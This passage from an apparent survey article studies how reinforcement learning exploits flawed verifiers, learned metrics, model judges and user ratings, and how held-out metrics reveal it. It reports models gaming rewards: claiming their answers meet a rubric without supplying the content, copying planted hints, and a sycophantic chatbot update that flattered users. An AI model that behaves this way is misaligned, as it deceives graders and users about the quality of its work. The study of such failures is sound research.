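As a remedy, the researchers recheck the same output on a logically equivalent task. They rename every train and car but leave properties such as colour unchanged. The red-car rule still works, but a list of trains fails because it uses names that no longer exist. This method, which they call isomorphic perturbation testing, needs only the model's output, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are secret. However, a "rule" that identifies each train by its particular combination of colours and shapes would still pass.

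The benchmark has four difficulty levels of 250 tasks each. The table shows results for the hardest level. The last column is the sum of the two before it, which is the score a model would have received from the direction check alone.

| Model | Found a rule that survives renaming | Passed only with the original names | Score without renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
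| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

GPT-5 nano would have ranked well above GPT-5 under the weaker verifier, even though it found a proper rule in only 3% of tasks. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it had more computation for reasoning. Most models that took shortcuts did so mainly on harder tasks.

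Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The eight models they classed as trained without it took no shortcuts. This comparison is only suggestive, because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo models trained with it took no shortcuts either. Comparing Olmo 3 32B with Olmo 3.1 32B is more informative, because the later model had more of the same kind of training. It took 13 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, while the earlier model took none.

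Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps. One copy earned its reward from the direction check with the original names, and the other from the check after renaming. The researchers recorded both scores (maximum 10) in both runs. When the reward used the original names, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The score with the original names then kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. When the reward used the check after renaming, the gap stayed close to zero.

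The evidence is only one run of each kind, on one type of task. Still, the growing gap is a direct observation of Δ*B*, and changing the verifier removed the gap.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

A simple error rate doesn't explain why false accepts multiplied in the logic experiment but not in the main SQL and code experiments. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the case in which a verifier errs at random. Suppose it accepts a correct output with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (the false-positive rate), whatever the output looks like. The outcome then depends on

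$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}.$$

If *J* is positive, correct outputs receive more reward on average than wrong ones, and GRPO makes them more common. If it is negative, training makes the model worse. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.3, so the model should still learn, but more slowly. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial random errors, and learning reversed when *J* changed sign.

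In theory, the model eventually becomes as good as it would with a perfect verifier, but in practice training stops before that. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that the models trained at *J* = 0.3 in this experiment scored 14.6 and 16.0, against 20.8 with correct rewards. The lower score came from the verifier whose errors were mostly false accepts.

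Real test suites make repeatable errors, because the same wrong program passes the same tests every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared repeatable errors with random ones. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task in which the correct answer is always known, and built specific faults into the verifier.

Random errors mostly delayed learning. Repeatable false rejections also mostly delayed it, because the model could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and continued to improve.

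Repeatable false accepts did more damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close, almost every output earned the full reward by about step 50. The rewards in each group were then equal, and learning stopped early. In another test, the verifier accepted any output that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

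The two words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. A model that opened with "Certainly!" still went on to do the arithmetic. A model that used the word "python" wrote a short program and then made up its result. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call the conditional advantage. If *S*ₜ is the set of sampled outputs that contain a trigger *t*, and *A*\* is the advantage an output would have under a perfect verifier, then

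$$C(t)=\mathrm{mean}\{A^*(y) : y\in S_t\}.$$

A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are better than average. In experiments with many three-token triggers, triggers that started out common and had a negative value led to collapse. Common triggers with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear before the model learned to exploit them.

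The verifier's initial error rate predicted poorly how well training would go. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the correct number. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the reward consistently pushed the model's answers in one direction.

A false accept must also earn more reward than the alternatives for training to reinforce it, as a small experiment by Rai and colleagues illustrates. They added a table of saved answers to the database and taught the model to look answers up there. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then cut lookups from 16.9% of test answers to 2.1%, even when the reward came only from the original database. Training outputs that used the table had earned an average reward of 0.65, compared with 0.88 for the others, so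 GRPO did not reinforce the habit.

Gupta and Joshi reach the same general conclusion, that whether a policy can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Their survey isn't fully independent support, because it takes its distinction between random and repeatable errors from Egashira and colleagues. It covers 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model.

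### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived the conditions under which repeatable false accepts mislead training. They assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct output, and that training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and *q* the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The probability of a correct output is then *p*(1 − *q*), and it changes over time at the rate

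$$(1-q)\frac{dp}{dt} - p\frac{dq}{dt}.$$

The first term is the gain from more outputs being accepted, and the second is the loss from more of the accepted outputs being wrong. The reward rises while correctness falls whenever

$$p\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

If the checking program's acceptance rate rises quickly enough, the model can become correct more often even as a larger share of its reward comes from wrong answers. A growing share of wrong answers among those accepted is therefore not enough to show that the model is becoming less accurate.

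In the simplest example, a model has only three possible outputs: one correct, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected. Each has its own adjustable score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Both accepted outputs earn the same reward, but each update raises their scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the more common one gets the larger increase. If the wrong accepted output is already more common than the correct one, its odds relative to the correct one therefore grow.

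Suppose a model initially gives the correct output with 20% probability, a wrong output that the checker accepts with 30%, and a rejected output with 50%. At first, training makes both accepted outputs more common and the rejected one less common. The correct output peaks at about 28%, when the wrong accepted one has reached about 57%. Few rejected outputs then remain to be replaced, so the wrong accepted output starts to replace the correct one as well, and correctness falls while the reward keeps rising. *J* starts at 0.625 and stays positive throughout, so it gives no warning of this decline, because the checker's errors always favour the same output.

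A real model's outputs share parameters, so an update aimed at one also affects the others. For this general case, let *s*_G, *s*_H and *s*_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, wrong but accepted, and rejected outputs. The share of wrong answers among the accepted ones grows if and only if

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

The second term is never negative, and it increases with *q*, so an error that is already common tends to become more common. The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour wrong accepted outputs over correct ones. It can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, the share of errors shrinks.

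In simulations with a simple policy, the change in correctness depended on what share of accepted outputs were initially wrong. When 10% were wrong, correctness improved along with the reward. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell from the start.

Moya and colleagues also tested a 500-million-parameter language model on a task that required replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was enough to pass. They first trained the model on a set of examples, of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint, and 40% were answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.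 The researchers designed this task to make the error easy to find and reproduce, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

The same analysis proves that nothing recorded during training can reveal the problem on its own. The proof compares two hypothetical worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted output is correct and one where some are wrong. Correctness doesn't affect the rewards or the updates, so training produces identical records in both worlds. A monitor that uses only those records must therefore raise an alarm equally often in each. The proof assumes that the monitor knows nothing else about the task. A person who knows what the digit rules require, for example, could spot a copied hint at once.

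Independently checking the correctness of some outputs is enough to change the result. In the digit task, the researchers checked a random sample of accepted outputs and added a correction that made the known errors less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted output and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.

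## Learned metrics, model judges and user ratings

A program can test whether a query returns the right rows, but not whether a translation reads well, a picture is attractive or an explanation is complete. For such tasks, developers take their scores from other neural networks or from people. Some of these networks are learned metrics, which developers train to predict the ratings people gave earlier outputs. Others are general language models that judge whether an output meets each criterion in a rubric.

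Learned metrics and model judges can both give a high score to a good paraphrase that BLEU would score at zero, but nobody can work out their errors in advance. Simple algebra shows that token F1 overrates a list of two guesses. A learned metric, however, may have billions of weights, and its developers discover an error only when they find an output it scores wrongly. Optimisation is good at finding such outputs, partly because the metric was trained mostly on ratings of ordinary outputs, which give little guidance on the unusual ones a policy may produce.

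### Choosing a translation by its score

Developers of translation systems often optimise for a learned metric without training the system on it. They use best-of-*n* sampling, which generates several candidate translations and keeps the one the metric scores highest. Like training, this favours translations that the metric overrates.

Some learned metrics need only the source text and the candidate. Translation researchers call this quality estimation, and the system simply returns the candidate with the highest estimate. Other metrics need a reference translation, which doesn't exist for a new text. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets around this by using the candidates as references for one another:

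$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} u(y_j, y)$$

Here *u*(*y*ⱼ, *y*) is the metric's score for candidate *y* when candidate *y*ⱼ serves as the reference. The chosen candidate is the one that agrees best with the others.

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) tested both methods on four translation tasks, two with a large model and two with a small one. In the simplest version, the system chose among up to 200 candidates with COMET-QE, a quality-estimation metric. The researchers scored the results with COMET, a closely related metric that does use a reference, and asked people to rate them from 1 to 5. Each cell shows the score for ordinary output, then the score after selection.

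| Task | COMET | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large model | 0.580 → 0.601 | 36.0 → 29.8 | 4.28 → 4.19 |
| English–Russian, large model | 0.536 → 0.621 | 23.9 → 20.3 | 3.62 → 3.25 |
| English–German, small model | 0.303 → 0.407 | 29.1 → 27.4 | 3.68 → 3.67 |
| English–French, small model | 0.481 → 0.555 | 38.1 → 35.6 | 3.92 → 3.63 |

COMET scores rose on all four tasks while human ratings fell, though one rating fell by only 0.01. Experts who marked errors in the Russian translations found 80 critical errors after selection, up from 49. BLEURT, another learned metric, also rose on all four tasks, so checking against it would not have revealed the drop in human ratings.

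BLEU fell each time, which matched the human ratings, but it was not a reliable guide either. The researchers also tried a tuned version that combined four quality-estimation metrics with the model's own probability for each translation, using weights set to maximise COMET on separate data. On the Russian task BLEU fell again, to 22.4, yet the experts judged these translations significantly better than ordinary output. The tuned version raised COMET by more than COMET-QE alone did on all four tasks, and the average human rating also rose on all four, significantly on the two with the small model. Optimising learned metrics can therefore improve translations, but a developer could not have told from the size of the COMET gain alone whether they had improved.

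### Related metrics share the error

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested the common assumption that a developer can select translations with one metric and safely evaluate them with another. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 candidate translations of each text and selected among them with one metric at a time. The table gives average scores over 14 language pairs. MetricX is an error score, so lower is better, and MetricX-QE is its reference-free version.

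| Selection method | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 18.1 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 17.6 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 18.5 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 19.9 |

Every kind of selection beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step, on all three learned metrics. Each metric improved most when it was used for the selection.

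Human raters then marked errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Selecting with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four cases the selected translations were significantly worse than greedy decoding's, including those that MetricX chose for Chinese to English. The same rater scored every version of a passage, so differences in strictness between raters did not affect the comparison, but each translation had only one rater.

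In one of the Chinese passages, for example, a customer asks whether an order has been sent, and the seller replies that it hasn't and can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller says the item is not in stock. The rater gave this translation 10 points for inaccuracy, but its MetricX error score was 0.26, better than the 0.66 of the correct greedy translation. Two other metrics, CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22, scored the mistranslation below the greedy version.

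Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding with a metric such as MetricX compares candidates only with one another, not with the source, so a fluent mistake that many candidates share can win. Earlier studies had found that people preferred the selected translations. They suggest this was because older systems wrote clumsy sentences and selection made them more fluent. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and raters scored them above the professional reference translations. On this account, selection could improve fluency less, and the losses in accuracy mattered more. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it on an older system.

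Combining metrics worked better. For each passage, the researchers ranked the 128 candidates by every metric in a group and chose the candidate with the best average rank. Raters judged translations chosen by the best combination significantly better than those from greedy decoding. If the metrics have different weaknesses, a mistranslation that scores too high on one will usually rank poorly on another, as the stock example did.

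### What the translation competitions found

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which teams translate the same unseen texts. In 2025, eleven teams reported using minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding and nine reported using quality estimation in other ways. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) presented the organisers' provisional results from automatic metrics. It warned that the scores might favour systems that use these methods, and that human evaluation would replace the provisional results.

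The provisional WMT25 ranking averaged five scores for most language pairs, two from language models acting as judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A) and three from learned metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in all but one language pair. However, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was considerably below the best systems in the human evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the language pairs that people rated. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still strong for its size, reaching the top group for 10 pairs among open-weight entries with at most 20 billion parameters.

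The organisers included the language-model judges partly to reduce the advantage of systems that select by learned metrics. But some teams used the same judging method, GEMBA-ESA, directly as a reward model. The overview of entries lists preference tuning for Shy-hunyuan-MT without naming the source of the preferences, so the system's fall in the ranking can't be attributed to GEMBA-ESA. Still, the case shows that averaging five scorers doesn't guarantee a fair ranking, even though averaging helped in the 2024 experiment.

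The 2025 competition also used automatic scores to choose which entries people would rate, so a system that the scores underrated might never have reached a human. The 2026 competition also relies on human evaluation, according to WMT's task description (2026).

*In the Blind* (2026) describes an attempt to build substitute reference translations for 16 language pairs by using quality-estimation metrics to select from 80,063 machine translations. The metrics scored fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations, and the selection program chose large numbers of these texts when it had no language restriction. This weakness was already known, and the GEMBA-ESA prompt names the target language to guard against it.

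The finished references were still useful. On the six language pairs that also had a human reference, they produced nearly the same ranking of systems as human judges did, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.82 for the human reference. That comparison used only one metric. Most of the project's other quality figures came from the same metrics that had selected the references, which *In the Blind* acknowledges is circular. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), from another entrant, reports that a contrastive method of reranking candidates agreed with human judgement much better than the standard methods did, so the weakness may be partly in how systems use the metrics.

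### Pictures that score higher and match the prompt less

Training can go further than selection, which can only return outputs the model has already written, because training makes high-scoring outputs more common and then searches from there. With images, the search can also be more direct, because learned image metrics are usually differentiable and a program can calculate which small change to a picture would raise its score fastest.

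Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, used this property to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which generates pictures from text prompts. For each picture *x* that scored below a cap, their method tried up to three changed versions *y*, each further along the direction of increasing reward. It accepted a change only if

$$R_\kappa(y)-R_\kappa(x) > \frac{\lVert y-x\rVert^2}{2\tau},$$

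where *R*_κ is the reward limited to the cap and τ sets the price of moving. The model then learned to produce the changed picture. The cap and the price discourage large changes for small gains, but both depend on the training reward, so they can't detect a picture that the reward overrates.

In one run, the reward was a prediction of how attractive people would find a picture. The researchers also scored the pictures with several metrics not used in the reward. PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 predict which pictures people prefer, and CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

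| Training updates | Aesthetic score (reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIPScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.16 | 20.62 | −0.49 | 0.239 | −6.58 |
| 50 | 8.84 | 19.90 | −0.84 | 0.155 | −5.90 |
| 100 | 9.35 | 18.91 | −1.27 | 0.123 | −6.28 |
| 200 | 9.66 | 18.43 | −1.56 | 0.099 | −6.71 |

The aesthetic score nearly doubled while CLIPScore fell by 59%. The predictor scores only the picture, so ignoring the prompt did not reduce the model's reward. HPSv3 ended close to where it began and was higher at update 50 than at the start, so Saini and colleagues overstate the result when they write that every other evaluator "collapses". A developer using HPSv3 as the only independent check would have seen a small improvement when CLIPScore had already fallen by a third.

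A run of the same length with PickScore as the reward did much better, raising PickScore from 20.62 to 23.78 and improving all four other metrics. However, the pictures for each prompt became less varied. The metrics were trained on similar kinds of human preferences, so part of their agreement may come from scoring the same features highly. For example, many of the pictures became more saturated, which the researchers attribute to a preference in the reward. They did not ask people to rate the results.

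HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 are two generations of the same preference metric. When HPSv2.1 was the reward, it rose from 0.207 to 0.360 in the first 100 updates, and HPSv3 rose from −6.44 to 7.12. Over the next 100 updates, HPSv2.1 kept rising but HPSv3 fell. The experiments with proxy and gold reward models showed the same pattern, but here the reference score was only another learned metric. A developer who stopped checking at update 100 would have concluded that the gain carried over to HPSv3.

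A small simulation by the same researchers suggests why problems can start late. It used a one-dimensional model and a learned reward that was accurate near real data but kept rising beyond it. For 15 rounds, their method placed at most 0.03% of its outputs outside the range of the data, while plain gradient ascent placed 16% there. From round 16, moving outputs near the edge of that range past it could increase their reward. By round 18, their method had more outputs outside the range than gradient ascent did, so its safeguards had delayed the failure but not prevented it.

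### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

A rubric seems harder to exploit than a single overall score, because it lists what a good answer must contain. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, used rubrics with positive weights for desired content and, in some datasets, negative weights for faults. If *g*ⱼ is 1 when the judge decides that criterion *j* applies to the answer and 0 otherwise, and *w*ⱼ is its weight, the reward is

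$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}.$$

An answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1. The judge was Qwen3-32B, which returned a list of true-or-false verdicts without reasons.

The researchers compared two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning on science questions. In the baseline, the model imitated complete answers from a larger teacher model that had access to the rubric. In their method, the model wrote the answers itself and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. They then trained both versions with GRPO on the rubric reward.

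The baseline increasingly wrote that its answers were correct and complete instead of supplying the content. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it wrote that its response contained the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this response 1.000 and gave 0.648 to a response from the other model that set out actual formulas.

By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the baseline's responses, compared with 1.7% for the other method. Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with new instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that satisfied each content criterion. A program removed credit when the quotation was missing or only a heading.

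| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Matching token probabilities | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The baseline lost about half of its score. Nearly all of the drop came from the revised instructions, since the score had already fallen to 0.422 before the program checked the quotations. The judge could detect most of the empty claims, but only after somebody had noticed the problem and mentioned it in the instructions.

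The small drop in the second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because unflagged responses kept their original scores and stricter grading therefore barely affected that model's score. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o-mini strictly graded every answer on a fixed set of test questions, and the second method's lead was much smaller, at 0.735 against 0.682 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.829 against 0.815 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The baseline may have done so much better in this comparison because the judge, questions or checkpoints were different.

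The false claims also slowed learning. At step 600, all eight of the baseline's responses earned full marks on the rubric for 41.2% of the questions. On those questions, the rubric scores gave GRPO no signal to favour one response over another, even if only some contained a real answer.

The habit may have come from the teacher. The researchers had told it to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and some of its answers may have described their own merits alongside real content. Reinforcement learning could then have strengthened these descriptions because they were an easier way to score points than real content. In another run, the researchers asked the teacher only for a complete answer, and the model wrote outlines. When explaining why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the effect on performance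 but did neither itself, and the judge still gave the response 30 points out of 30.

By step 896, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of the responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The search could also flag legitimate step-by-step advice, so not every flagged response was an exploit. But changing the teacher's instructions had evidently replaced one way of satisfying the judge with another. Searching for the phrases used in the claims of compliance would not have found the outlines.

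### When users supply the score

User ratings avoid the errors of a model judge, but they measure whether a person liked a reply, not whether it was accurate or good for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

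User approval influenced both the training of the update and the decision to release it. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Before release, the company also ran A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare the results with the old model's. Its measures in such tests include the same thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

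The test used new conversations, so it could have caught ordinary overfitting. It was poorly suited to catching flattery, because users who approve of flattering replies in the training data are likely to approve of them in a test too. OpenAI's offline evaluations also looked good, but none of those used for the release decision tracked sycophancy.

Some expert testers who tried the model by hand had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

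The reward and the release test overlapped only partly because the thumbs ratings were one reward among several. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signals together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Other changes in the same update, including memory and fresher data, may have contributed. OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings, so their share of the effect is unknown.

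## Testing with a stricter metric kept out of training

A metric other than user approval might have caught the sycophancy that OpenAI's tests on new conversations missed. A second metric reveals less if it shares the reward's errors.

### Why new questions are not enough

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much a model gains from seeing the test questions during reinforcement learning. They trained with GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. For each of four benchmarks, they trained one copy of a model on the training questions and another on the test questions, then scored both on the test questions. The table shows the percentages for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The first three benchmarks are mathematics, and HeadQA comes from Spanish medical exams.

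| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 |
| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 |
| HeadQA | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 |

Training on the test questions added at most 0.4 points. The difference was also small with another training algorithm, with a Llama model and on other subjects.

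When the researchers used supervised training on worked solutions instead, the copy that had not seen the test questions scored about 5% to 36% lower than the copy that had. Supervised training also damaged some of the models, which makes this contrast harder to interpret. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model fell to 64.2% even when it trained on the test questions.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks can no longer measure further progress in reinforcement learning. More favourably, the models may have memorised little and learned something general. Either way, comparing training and test scores shows almost nothing about what the model learned. The 5-point gain on MATH could come from better reasoning or from learning to put the answer where the scorer extracts it.

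### What a second metric shows

Let *M*₁ be the shared formula and *M*₂ a held-out metric on the same scale. Each equals the true quality *T* plus its own error:

$$M_1 = T + B_1, \qquad M_2 = T + B_2$$

Subtracting the change in one from the change in the other removes *T*:

$$\Delta M_1 - \Delta M_2 = \Delta B_1 - \Delta B_2$$

The difference between the two measured gains therefore equals the difference between the two metric-specific gains. A developer can calculate the first difference without knowing true quality.

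Suppose the shared score rises by 12 points and the held-out score by 5. If the held-out metric's error has not changed, 5 points of the gain are real and 7 are specific to the shared formula. But suppose both metrics favour long answers, and longer answers have added 3 points to each. The gap is still 7 points, but only 2 points of the shared score's gain are real and the other 10 are not. An exploit that raises both scores equally leaves no gap, which is why BLEURT did not reveal the problem in the translation experiment where it rose along with COMET while human ratings fell.

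A gap can also appear without overfitting. If a strict metric rejects a fifth of all correct answers because of their wording, a real improvement of 10 points will show up as 8. The missing 2 points come from the strict metric's errors, but they look like overfitting to the shared metric.

The gap is easier to interpret when both metrics simply accept or reject each output and the held-out metric accepts nothing that the shared formula rejects. If *D* is the share of outputs that pass the shared formula but fail the held-out metric, then

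$$\Delta M_1 - \Delta M_2 = \Delta D.$$

The developer can read a sample of these outputs and count how many are really wrong. When Zhang did this for Python programs, fewer than half of the outputs that failed only the larger test suite were confirmed errors.

The test also needs enough questions. Suppose *D* rises from 5% to 10% during training. With 500 questions, one output per question and independent samples before and after, the standard error of the change is about 1.7 points, so the rise is clear. With 50 questions, it is about 5.2 points, and the same rise could easily be due to chance.

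Developers can get a second metric by applying a stricter rule to the same output, adding cases or conditions the output must satisfy, or using a different instrument, such as human raters or an unrelated model judge.

### A tighter rule on the same output

Testing with a stricter metric takes the least work of the options because it needs only the saved outputs. For example, a developer can use exact match to check a policy trained on token F1. In mathematics, the developer can change the rule that finds the final answer in a long solution.

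A small experiment from 2026 compared three scoring rules on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The prompt told the model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to put its final answer between two tags. The most lenient rule accepted an output if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it, the second checked only the last number, and the third checked only the text between the tags. The experimenter then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to identify the final answer the model actually gave in each of 500 outputs, after checking that Haiku agreed with hand labels on 48 of 50. By this standard, 140 of the 500 outputs were correct.

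| Rule | Correct outputs accepted (of 140) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 360) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the output | 135 | 57 | 0.813 |
| Last number | 128 | 5 | 0.938 |
| Between the tags | 44 | 2 | 0.473 |

The experimenter also trained the model with GRPO on 100 problems, using a different reward in each run. One reward depended only on whether the output used the tags, regardless of the answer. The share of outputs in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy under the last-number rule fell from 0.228 to 0.025. A developer who tracked only the reward would have reported a perfect score. Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 20 steps. By step 40 nearly every output received the full reward, so GRPO had almost nothing left to learn from, and the reward did nothing to restore the lost accuracy. Format and accuracy measure different things, so the difference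 between these two changes isn't a metric-specific gain.

Another run used the tag rule as its reward, so both scores measure accuracy. The tag score rose 17 points, from 0.100 to 0.270, but last-number accuracy rose only from 0.265 to 0.282. Meanwhile, the share of outputs with tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890. If tagged answers had stayed as accurate as they were at the start, the extra tags alone would have raised the score to 0.213, about two thirds of the gain. Most of the apparent improvement in mathematics therefore came from the model following the format instruction more often.

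In this run, the held-out rule was more lenient than the tag rule, whose main error was rejecting correct answers that had no tags. Training reduced that error. A stricter metric exposes wrong answers that the shared formula accepts, but if the formula's errors are mostly rejections of correct answers, the developer needs a more lenient metric.

With the lenient rule as the reward, the lenient score rose by 12.1 points and last-number accuracy by 7.7. The gap between them grew by 4.4 points, but it had grown by only 1.1 points at the previous measurement, 20 steps earlier. Relying on the final measurement alone could easily have misled the experimenter about how much of the gain was specific to the metric.

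The last-number rule was the most faithful but made the worst reward in the final test. Each model answered 50 new problems, choosing the most probable token at every step, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers. The untrained model got 23 right, as did the model trained with the lenient rule. The model trained with the tag rule got 24, and the one trained with the last-number rule got only 16.

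This is weak evidence. Each reward had one seed, the model had only half a billion parameters, and a difference of seven questions out of 50 could be due to chance. The order also changed when the models sampled their answers. Under the last-number metric, the model trained on that metric scored 0.325, compared with 0.343 for the model trained on the lenient rule and 0.282 for the one trained on the tag rule. Still, the result is consistent with Raychev and colleagues' finding that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories was a poor guide to its value as a reward. A rule that measures well can therefore be kept for testing, even if it makes a poor reward.

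### Added cases and conditions

A stricter metric still scores the same answer to the same question, so an output that is right by luck passes unless the developer also changes the situation, as the tests with hidden database copies and renamed trains did.

Chen and colleagues changed the rules of mathematics problems. In one altered problem, addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, and the task is to evaluate (3*x* − 2)/(*x* − 2) at *x* = 0. The answer under the new rule is 3, but the model used the ordinary order and answered 1. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and 36.0%. Three doctoral students checked 50 altered problems and found about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable, so faulty problems explain only a small part of the drop.

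The researchers take the results as evidence that the models recite memorised rules. That may be true, but they give no scores on the altered problems from before reinforcement learning, when the models may have ignored the new rules just as often. In the notation above, the experiment measures a difference between *M*₁ and *M*₂ after training, but not how either changed.

Another of their tests does include the starting model. They trained on 2,000 closely related problems, then tested on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar to the training problems than the one before. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the most similar set, 5 on the middle one and 1.25 on the fourth, and lost 2.5 on the least similar. The sets are small, but the steady decline suggests that some of the improvement was specific to one type of problem. Because the scoring formula stayed the same,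 this test can't detect errors in the formula.

Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, built hidden evaluations into 1,000 research tasks for AI agents. Each task comes from a published paper, and the agent tries to beat the paper's method. The agent can run a visible evaluation as often as it likes. Once it declares it has finished, the system makes its method read-only and runs the hidden evaluation from a clean copy. The hidden evaluation may use new samples, particular subgroups, harder inputs or related metrics.

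The visible and hidden evaluations need to be about equally difficult. If the hidden one were harder, even methods that had not overfitted would score lower on it and look as if they had.

The researchers tested frontier models on ten of the tasks. When agents started from the paper's own method, 8% of runs beat that method on the visible evaluation but did worse than it on the hidden one. When agents had to invent a method from scratch, 5% of runs did the same. The rank correlation between visible and hidden scores was 0.57 in the first setting and 0.69 in the second, so most gains carried over at least in part.

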